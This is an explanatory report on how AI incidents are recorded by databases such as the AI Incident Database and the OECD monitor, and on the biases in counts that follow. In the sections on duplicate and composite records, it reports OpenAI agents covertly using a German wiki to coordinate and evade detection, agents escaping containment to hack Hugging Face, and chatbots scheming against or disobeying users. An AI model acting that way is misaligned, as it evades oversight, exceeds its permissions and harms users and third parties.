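# How AI harms are documented outside incident databases, and what that does to the evidence

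## Incident databases, official registers and the sources outside them

Broadly defined, an artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system played a meaningful part in harm or near harm. Examples on the AI Incident Database's *About* page include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that triggers a market crash and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. More recent cases involve fraud with cloned voices, invented citations in court filings and chatbots that allegedly reinforced a user's delusions.

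No law requires anyone to report most AI harms. The public learns about them largely from informal documentation, meaning records that people made for some other purpose, such as news stories, lawsuits, forum posts, videos and personal testimony. An incident database is a public collection whose editors or software turn source documents into standard entries. An official register collects reports made under a legal duty or a public authority's reporting scheme, such as those for vehicle crashes and the side effects of medicines.

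The best-known databases of AI harm draw mostly on news stories and other informal sources, so comparing "formal" evidence from databases with "informal" evidence from elsewhere often means comparing a catalogue with the material it lists. The catalogue adds order, dates and categories, but rarely an event that no reporter, litigant or user had already made public. The people who run the databases acknowledge this. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, for example, advises readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", meaning those that became notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

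### Where the line falls between incident and hazard

On 26 August 2025 a robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. Nobody reported a collision. The event counts as an "incident" under some definitions but not others.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the Zoox turn as Incident 1539, *Zoox Robotaxi Crossed Into Opposing Lane and Stopped Near Oncoming Traffic* (2026). The editors' guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm means that the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system prevented it. For example, it is near harm if a robot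 moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses. The Zoox turn is a hazard under that definition.

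The OECD's own database does not always keep to this. Software labels the entries, and in *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (OECD, 2025) it classed as an incident a robotaxi that drove a passenger through a red light into a police standoff, because this was "direct harm or risk of harm". Under the definitions paper, risk of harm without actual harm is a hazard. A researcher who filters the OECD data for incidents to remove near misses will therefore still have some of them.

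The two collections also differ in how they treat warnings. In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a speech by China's minister of state security about AI-driven espionage and a television interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI agents could take over the internet. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude such forecasts, and they keep a separate category, the "issue", for hazards or vulnerabilities not tied to an event.

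In the AIID, a report is a source document, and an incident is the editors' summary of an event, which can have one or many reports. In the Zoox case, the company filed a recall notice in December 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. TechCrunch's article *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025) drew on those filings to describe a recall of 332 vehicles. The AIID's editors created their entry on 18 June 2026, almost ten months after the turn, and stored the article as a report under it. This record starts with an official document, but most AI harms have no such document, and their records start with the press or the person harmed.

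### The three main public databases

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. Writing in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he recalls his reasoning that the aviation and nuclear power industries systematically collect their failures and learn from them, while companies deploying AI kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, helped at first. The database launched publicly in November 2020, according to posts on its *Blog*, and is now run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was founded for the purpose.

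AI incident databases are modeled on systems in aviation and computer security. Turri and Dzombak describe several of those fields' systems in *Why We Need to Know More*. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates each accident it lists. The Aviation Safety Reporting System holds more than a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others who were there. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives analysts a common language for publicly known flaws.

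The AIID could copy the idea of a shared catalogue, but not the legal duty that supplies aviation with reports. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and no equivalent requirement existed for AI. The initial collection therefore began with links that two researchers had gathered. A research assistant added to it by reading the first three pages of Google results for related search terms.

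McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would later contribute their own records. Eight years on, he writes, this has not happened in the way he hoped, and he gives two reasons. A company that writes a frank account of a harm may have to hand it to the other side in a lawsuit. Governments find it politically easier to collect data on security flaws than data that could increase the liability of powerful firms. If he is right, the dependence on outside sources is a lasting problem, because the parties that know most about AI failures have a standing reason not to write them down.

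The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), and 1,460 by May 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The database's *Light-rail systems* page shows an Incident 1853, dated 16 November 2026. Editors merge and retire some records, so this identification number is not a count, but it suggests a total of roughly 1,800.

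The submissions are mainly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AIID's own table of contributors credits 3,336, well over half, to its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. Only one of the five newest reports on the AIID's home page in mid-November 2026 was a news-agency story. The others were notices from a Japanese city, a New York medical institution, the Slovenian medical chamber and the research organisation Epoch AI. All four are still informal documentation in the sense above, because their purpose was to inform patients or the public, not to fill a register.

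The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is much larger and works differently. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and its first phase began in 2023. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, it is meant to inform policymakers in real time and to provide a "reality check" on whether the OECD's definitions work in practice. It draws only on news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out and label the relevant events. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims. It plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and an open submission process.

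In May 2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By September the combined total was about 17,000, around ten times the size of the AIID. This does not mean AIM captures ten times as many harms, because hazards made up over a third of the May total, and an article published more than four days after an event is likely to create a second entry for that event.

The third collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a British project that Charlie Pownall, an independent adviser, started in 2019. Agarwal and Nene found that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Pownall co-wrote, puts the total at more than 1,500, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports.

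AIAAIC has the widest scope of the three. Agarwal and Nene object that it lists smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, a harm caused by the industry rather than by any AI system's output. The objection seems fair if the aim is to study how AI systems fail. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD definition. This is less convincing, because Perset and Aranda give copyright infringement during training as an example of a harm that can occur before anyone deploys the system.

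### What the law requires, and what the public can read

Official registers have one large advantage over all three databases, because a named party must report to them whether or not a journalist takes an interest. For AI, these reporting duties are recent and narrow.

| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies | Can the public read the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | High-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | No duty to publish |
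| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | Since January 2026 | No duty to publish |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | From January 2027 | No duty to publish |
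| US standing general order on vehicle crashes | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Certain crashes | Since 2021 | Yes, though NHTSA withholds some details |

This account of the EU and state laws follows Mengesha and colleagues. The new European dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Because Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before the postponed duties begin.

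Even then, the reports will cover only a small part of the harm AI causes. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which Agarwal and Nene quote, requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this leaves out many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard. The reports go to national authorities under Article 73 and to the EU's AI Office under Article 55, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. The two American state laws are narrower still. Neither would cover, for example, the $13,000 extortion with a purportedly cloned voice described in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident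 reports. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create a way to report incidents at the federal level.

Vehicles are the exception, because road-safety law already existed. Mengesha and colleagues consider crash filings one of the few sources authoritative enough to take a harm figure from directly. But even a mandatory register omits events outside its scope. The Zoox turn involved no crash, so a crash register would have missed it. It reached the public record only because recall law required a separate filing.

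The public has no official register for chatbots, image generators, hiring software and most other AI products. The new laws will not change that soon, because the authorities that receive reports under them will not make most of those reports public.

### From a count to a rate

A risk assessor usually wants to know how often a harm occurs, and a database supplies only a count of entries. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count mixes together at least three things. One can write the relation roughly as

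N ≈ E × h × p

where N is the number of recorded incidents, E is exposure, h is the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and p is the inclusion probability, the chance that a harm of the given kind ends up in the record. If N doubles, any of the three may have doubled, and the count alone cannot show which.

Exposure is how many people could have been harmed, or how many uses or decisions could have caused harm. If robotaxi collisions double in a year while the fleet drives four times as far, the collision rate per mile halves. For most kinds of AI harm, the usage figures needed to calculate a rate either do not exist or are not public.

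Selection bias arises because p differs from one harm to another. Between May and July 2026 the AIID gained a cluster of entries from Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election media led him to search the local press and work backwards. The cluster reflects that search, and he warns against treating it as a measure of how often such harms occur in Kosovo.

Severity skew is the form of this error in which the share of severe harms in the record differs from their share among all harms. Suppose one harm in a hundred is severe, but one recorded harm in five is. The record then overstates the severe share twentyfold, even if every entry is accurate. Mengesha and colleagues suggest how this could happen. A fatal collision that a regulator investigates is very likely to enter a database, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few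 people speak English may never do so.

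## How an event becomes a database record

Most harms never reach a database editor. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path to a database entry as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with the database's scope. The inclusion probability p is the chance that a harm gets through all six.

### The six filters

Detection depends on whether anyone can notice the harm. Relatives know that someone has died, but when a biased scoring model marks down a loan applicant, the applicant sees only a refusal that looks like any other. Attribution requires someone to connect the harm with AI. A family that finds months of chatbot conversations on a phone can do this, but the loan applicant may not know that the bank used a model. Recording requires someone to create a record of the harm, such as saved conversations, medical notes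 or a log of the model's decisions, and the record must survive.

Disclosure happens when the record reaches someone who reports it. The Zoox turn was disclosed because recall law required the company to file a notice. A company that quietly replaces a faulty model may never tell anyone why. Capture happens when the database picks up the report. Scope is the last check, when editors or software decide whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

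As a formula, the inclusion probability is

p = p(detection) × p(attribution) × p(recording) × p(disclosure) × p(capture) × p(scope)

Each factor is the probability that a case passes one filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The condition matters because the filters are not independent. Few deaths lead to a news story or a lawsuit, but the share is much higher when the family blames a chatbot and has kept the conversations. The disclosure factor is the rate within that smaller group.

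Mengesha and colleagues put no numbers on the filters. The values in this table are invented to show how the multiplication works for the kind of chatbot-related death that attracts publicity and for a loan refusal caused by biased credit scoring.

| Filter | Chatbot death (invented) | Biased credit scoring (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
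| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Disclosure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Scope | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| All six | about 27% | about 0.05% | about 567 |

On these figures, 1,000 chatbot deaths would leave about 272 records, and 100,000 cases of biased scoring would leave about 48. The database would hold more than five times as many deaths as scoring cases, even though the scoring cases were a hundred times as common. No single filter passes deaths at more than six times the rate of scoring cases, but the six modest differences multiply to make a death 567 times as likely to be recorded. This is what Mengesha and colleagues mean by biases that "compound multiplicatively".

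The same arithmetic shows the limits of a better database. If the editors caught every public report of biased scoring, the capture factor would rise from 0.3 to 1 and the number of records from 48 to 160. The other filters would still exclude nearly all of the 100,000 cases, 99,800 of which never became a public report.

Real cases do not always pass through the filters in this order. A researcher who obtains a lender's data may detect the harm, attribute it, document it and publish it in a single study. Mengesha and colleagues place such cases in a middle group, along with bias claims that become public through litigation. In their middle group, someone can detect and record the harm, but attribution or disclosure is slow. The formula also assumes that each harm produces at most one record, which is often untrue for one of the two main databases.

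### Who supplies the AI Incident Database

A database controls only two of the filters, capture and scope. At the AIID, both depend on people, because someone has to submit a source and an editor has to accept it.

Of the 5,866 submissions up to May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues attribute 4,932 to 123 named contributors and 934 to an unknown number of anonymous ones. Atherton submitted 3,336, and the other 122 named contributors submitted about 1,600, or 13 each on average. Most contributors submit what they happen to come across in their reading. Some also run keyword alerts and searches, or use language models and Google Translate to follow the press in other languages.

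Submissions were already concentrated two years earlier. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024 and found that the top seven submitters accounted for over 70% of them. Those seven include "Anonymous", which covers an unknown number of people, and the AIAAIC collection. The other five are named people, who supplied 341 incidents, or 52% of the total.

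The sources are more varied than the submitters. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) put the number of source domains at 1,200, for a little over 3,000 reports. Still, eight British and American news outlets supplied 632 of the reports that Agarwal and Nene counted, roughly a fifth of the total at the time. The Guardian supplied the most, with 143.

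The capture factor depends heavily on what the few regular contributors read, which languages they follow and how much time they have. The Kosovo cluster came from one editor's search, and entries could just as easily fall because an editor was on holiday.

### What the editors accept

Once a source arrives, an editor applies five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in the October 2026 version of their guide:

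1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

An event can qualify even if the exact model is unknown, as long as the source establishes that some AI capability played a part. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, which need not be the main cause. If a company's AI initiative exposes employees' data through an ordinary failure of access controls, the event does not qualify, because AI had nothing to do with the leak.

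The harm question excludes much of what users complain about. An invented legal citation counts once a lawyer has filed it in court, but usually not if a colleague catches it in a private draft. An outage that keeps thousands of people from using a chatbot for an afternoon does not count unless it has some serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. But the evidence threshold is fairly low, since one source that clearly supports the essential event can be enough.

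Editors build each new entry on a baseline report, and Atherton and McGregor rank the kinds of source that can serve as one. Public primary documents, such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, come first. Independent reporting with clear sourcing comes second, and specialised or local sources with facts that nobody else has come third. Firsthand social-media posts come last. An editor can use one when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. Atherton and McGregor advise against screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace.

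This order makes sense for accuracy, though primary documents have their own weakness. Atherton and McGregor note that an institution's account can be authoritative about what it did but self-protective about who was responsible. The order also reduces coverage. If a victim describes a harm in a post and deletes it a week later, before anyone has saved it, the editors have nothing to use.

Later sources about the same event join the existing entry. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another report under the same incident. Lawsuits, recalls and apologies are normally added to the entry too, so a death that generates two years of coverage should still be one incident.

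Editors have to use more judgement when harms are repeated or drawn out. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm's role began or when the harm ended, and an editor could reasonably count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. The database has one entry for the scandal and one for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Crash reports often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell one case from another. Atherton and McGregor deliberately allow some entries to overlap, so a coordinated campaign and an episode within it can each have an entry if the episode has, for example, a separate victim or a separate official response.

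Aggregate claims are the most important exclusion for anyone interested in how common a harm is. Editors normally leave out claims that can't be traced to identifiable events, and they file a study that finds only a statistical disparity as an "issue". Evidence of biased credit scoring is often a statistical disparity of this kind. If this exclusion lowered the scope factor in the invented example from 0.8 to 0.2, the 48 records would become 12.

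The rule appears stricter than earlier practice. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed harms to society at large, even when nobody could identify an injured individual. Their example was an entry on YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. The database may therefore have applied different scope rules to entries from different years.

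The AIID records allegations without judging them, and its editors word entries accordingly. They use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" in a title while a lawsuit is pending, and keep the word after a settlement in which nobody admits fault. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state the finding directly. When a company admits the event but disputes the cause, they state the event as fact and stay cautious about the cause. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example by showing that a forensic report on a supposed deepfake was forged, editors are supposed to revise the entry and may reclassify or remove it. Anyone who counts entries without reading these qualifiers gives an untested accusation the same weight as a court's finding.

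### How software builds the OECD monitor

AIM has no submitters, and software does the editing. Its news supplier, Event Registry, groups articles about the same event into clusters, and AIM takes in those with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". The OECD describes a two-step procedure, dating from November 2024, for filtering these clusters. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) first discards clusters whose summaries seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger model (GPT-4o) then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

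The models then repeat the classification on the full text of each article, and the cluster takes the label that most of its articles received. A cluster first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. The label therefore depends partly on how news outlets framed the story and how many framed it that way.

A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles, which the software selects from different outlets by each outlet's ranking in its own country. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the software creates a new entry.

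The process runs daily on events between one and four days old. For four days after an event, the software adds new articles to the same entry, a window the OECD chose to catch the peak of media coverage. Later articles create duplicate entries. Mengesha and colleagues think these probably affect the counts, since coverage often continues for months or even years as the first reports give way to analysis and trend stories.

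About 1,000 clusters a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards according to the OECD's summary table, but an average of 30 according to a note below it. AIM's total grew from 14,530 in May 2026 to about 17,000 in September, or by roughly 20 a day. On any of these figures, the software rejects at least 97% of the clusters, so the count is sensitive to small errors. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the unrelated clusters, they would add about ten false entries a day. The OECD's description of the method includes no error rate.

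Before November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning techniques to choose its entries. The OECD is relabelling that earlier material with the new method. Until it finishes, differences between, say, 2023 and 2026 could partly reflect the change in how entries were selected.

### One event as several records

In 2026 OpenAI agents used a German programming wiki, DseWiki, as a message board for about two months before anyone noticed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists one entry for this, Incident 1668, which is dated 24 May 2026 and has three reports attached and the word "reportedly" in its title.

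The OECD's AIM has at least three records of the same event, and two of them have the wrong year. The summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* places the takeover in "spring 2024", and the summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* has it "starting May 2023". *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date for the event and combines it with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

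The records also differ in other fields. Two of them list the general public as the affected group and reputational harm as the only type of harm. The combined record lists businesses, and adds economic or property harm. A researcher who sorted AIM's entries by year, victim or type of harm would find this one event in several places.

Both wrong dates were still in AIM in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the OECD has corrected them since. The software writes the summary when it adds the entry, and the OECD describes no later step in which a person or a model checks the date. One plausible explanation for the errors is that news articles often mention a month or season without the year, and a language model trained mostly on older text may then supply a past year.

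AIID editors follow an explicit order of preference when dating an incident. Atherton and McGregor put the day of the harmful event first, then the earliest documented harm in an ongoing episode, then the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and last the publication date of the baseline report. If only a lawsuit's filing date is available, the entry's date may still be a year or more after the harm, but an editor's note should explain the choice.

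Follow-up coverage is one source of the extra records. By 7 September, coverage of the wiki story had turned to politics, with Fortune (2026) reporting a promise of congressional hearings if the Democrats won the House. AIM's combined record also mentions an EU investigation. Under the AIID's rules, such developments would go in the existing entry.

Records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were split in the same way, over a shorter period. The OECD's first AIM record, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 21 July. Three more followed: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) on 28 July, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) on 31 July, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) on 6 August. Counting the combined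 wiki record, at least five entries include the attack.

The four-day window cannot fully explain the separate records, because those of 28 and 31 July are only three days apart. The similarity check, which is meant to merge related entries, also failed to merge them. The later stories did contain new facts, including a breach of a customer account at the cloud company Modal Labs and further cases of agents escaping their test environments. A human editor might have created a second entry for some of these, but would be unlikely to create a fifth for the attack itself.

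### Many events as one record

The opposite error occurs when a news story covers many cases and the database records them as one. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study of 698 incidents in which AI systems had schemed against or disobeyed their users, collected from conversations people had shared online. The OECD's AIM stored the press coverage as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. It is unclear whether the OECD has since split or relabelled the record.

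The labels on the individual articles show how the majority rule works. The record lists 15 articles, all about the same study. The software classed 14 as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard. The hazard label went to an article in The Cool Down, which the model classed as reporting no direct harm. Two of the Greek articles have identical headlines, which suggests that a reprinted text can count twice towards the majority.

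A record like this is a composite narrative, meaning a report about a pattern or many cases that the database stores as one incident. Counting it as one incident understates the study's cases by a factor of 698. Treating it as a single event is also misleading, because the study was published in late March 2026 but the incidents took place over the preceding six months. The AIID's current rules would treat such a study as an issue, unless editors could identify individual cases within it.

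Mengesha and colleagues ran into both errors when they searched the two databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM returned 8 matching entries for the United States for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of raw entries rose nearly tenfold, but four individual cases are too few to support any trend.

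The AIID returned fewer entries, 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but had the same problem. Of the 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite narratives. The researchers' software estimated how many harms each entry represented, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that came from two composites, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm. The 2025 total therefore depends almost entirely on how an analyst handles those two entries.

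To allow for both errors, the relation between harms and records needs one more factor:

N ≈ E × h × p × d

The new factor, d, is the average number of entries for each event that gets into the database. For the wiki takeover, d is 1 in the AIID and at least 3 in AIM. For the cases in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study, d is 1/698 if none has an entry of its own. There is no reason to expect d to stay constant over time, because it rises with follow-up coverage and falls when reporters write about patterns instead of single cases.

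Mengesha and colleagues argue that, given how many harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This holds as long as the missing cases outnumber the duplicates, that is, if p × d is below 1. It very likely is for biased credit scoring or harmful chatbot conversations. For rare events that almost every news outlet covers, p may be close to 1, and then any duplication pushes the count above the true number. For example, an analyst who used AIM's raw entries as a minimum for takeovers of websites by AI agents would count three when there had been only one.

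## News reporting and independent investigators

AIM and the AIID depend so heavily on news stories that they can record little beyond what reporters found out and editors chose to publish.

### What each reporting method can establish

Reporters learn of many harms from tips. A tip on its own establishes very little, so the story depends on what the reporter finds by following it up.

Interviews with the people harmed record what they say they experienced. Interviews with insiders can reveal what a company knew and when, which outsiders can rarely learn otherwise. Readers cannot judge an anonymous insider's position or motives, so they have to rely on the news organisation's judgement.

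A leaked internal document, if authentic, is strong evidence of what a company knew or allowed. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The document showed what the rule had been, but not how many children had had such conversations.

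Records requests oblige public bodies, such as police forces, courts and welfare agencies, to release documents or data, but they don't apply to private companies. They sometimes yield a complete dataset instead of a handful of cases. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used one to obtain the scores of thousands of people arrested in one Florida county from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The reporters compared the scores with later criminal records and calculated error rates for Black and white defendants, which requires data on everyone scored and not only the people misjudged. They also published the data, so the software's developer, which disputed their conclusion, could run its own analysis. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites COMPAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as harms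 that investigative journalists helped to expose.

Reporters and media watchdogs also run tests. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that TikTok steered new users towards false or misleading content about the war in Ukraine within an hour of their signing up. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses this as an example of a typical social media incident in the AIID. Such a test shows what a system does under the test's conditions, and others can repeat it, but it does not show how many ordinary users had the same experience or whether it harmed any of them.

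### What editors leave out

News editors favour stories that are new, involve a conflict, have an identifiable victim or concern a famous company. Richards and colleagues note that the press tends to publish surprising or controversial incidents, and that harms nobody has yet clearly described or investigated are likely to be missing.

Because news outlets prefer novel stories, coverage of a harm can fall while the harm rises. The first scam with a cloned voice is international news, but after thousands of them, another may not even make the local paper. As such scams become common, the press covers a smaller share of them, and the number of stories may level off while the number of victims grows.

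Harms are much easier to report when their victims can be identified. Allaham and colleagues collected stories that included the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software had flagged her as a carjacking suspect. She could describe her arrest to a reporter. Other stories concerned mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. To report this kind of discrimination, a journalist first needs someone to analyse the lending data.

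Famous companies also appear often in the record. Richards and colleagues listed 16 large technology companies and found that at least one of them was a developer or deployer in 35% of AIID incidents. These companies have the most users, which probably accounts for part of that share. The figure alone cannot show how much comes from editors' preference for familiar names.

### Studies of AI coverage

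Allaham and colleagues measured which AI risks the press covers in six countries. They used GDELT, a public index of world news, to find English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Filtering left 178,172 links, but the researchers could retrieve only 31,252 articles, from 115 sites, because of dead pages and paywalls. The language model GPT-4o found 36,793 negative effects of AI in 12,385 of these articles and sorted each effect into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The model's average F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.90 on 300 effects the researchers had labelled by hand.

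The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered four of the categories. One article can count in several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
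| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. A South African article was almost 1.8 times as likely as an Israeli one to cover socioeconomic or environmental risks. Databases that relied on different countries' press would therefore hold different mixes of harms, even if AI had the same effects in each country.

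The least covered category was human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human agency. It appeared in 9.3% of articles. That share has probably risen since the sample ended in October 2024, given how fast AIM's raw entries on chatbots and self-harm grew in 2025.

Allaham and colleagues also compared 7,893 US articles by the political leaning of the outlet, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-biased outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles and left-biased outlets in 24.9%, but the two groups often reported different things. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets reported on the mortgage algorithms and the wrongful arrest. A count of stories about "discrimination"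 combines all of these. The right-biased group also has only about 460 articles, so a few outlets could account for much of its result.

The study counts any negative effect that an article mentions, including forecasts of human extinction. Its percentages therefore cover everything the press was worried about, only some of which had already happened.

In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, published on the AIID's blog, three George Washington University students (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) used language-processing software to group the database's news reports from 1996 to 2024 by similarity. Robots and self-driving cars formed prominent clusters between 2015 and 2018. Robot stories then declined sharply, while stories about systems with broad social effects, such as predictive policing, became more common. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the growth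 was in stories about generative AI. Self-driving cars remained a clear cluster throughout.

The students suggest that robot stories declined because journalists' interest shifted. The decline could equally reflect a change in what contributors submitted to the AIID, since the analysis covers only articles that reached the database. The students attribute a dip in 2022 to data collection rather than a real fall in incidents. They give no figures for the size of the clusters, so the trends are based on reading the plots by eye.

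### Who answers for a failure

News stories seldom explain why a system failed. Turri and Dzombak, among others, have criticized the AIID's articles for containing too little technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. Richards and colleagues accept this criticism but mention one exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. A later study identified 24 sources of risk behind that crash, but its author could use public reports by official investigators, which most AI incidents lack.

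Richards and colleagues instead treat the articles as evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after something goes wrong. They downloaded the AIID in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and labelled each incident by who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents where editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", and compared similar incidents with and without a response.

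The database defines a response as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, 97% did not fit this definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others contained company comments to a journalist or regulator, often blaming someone else. For example, when a sepsis prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model. Only five responses were official and proactive, including a Microsoft blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages. According to Richards and colleagues, these statements expressed an intention to learn but did not describe any lessons or specific changes.

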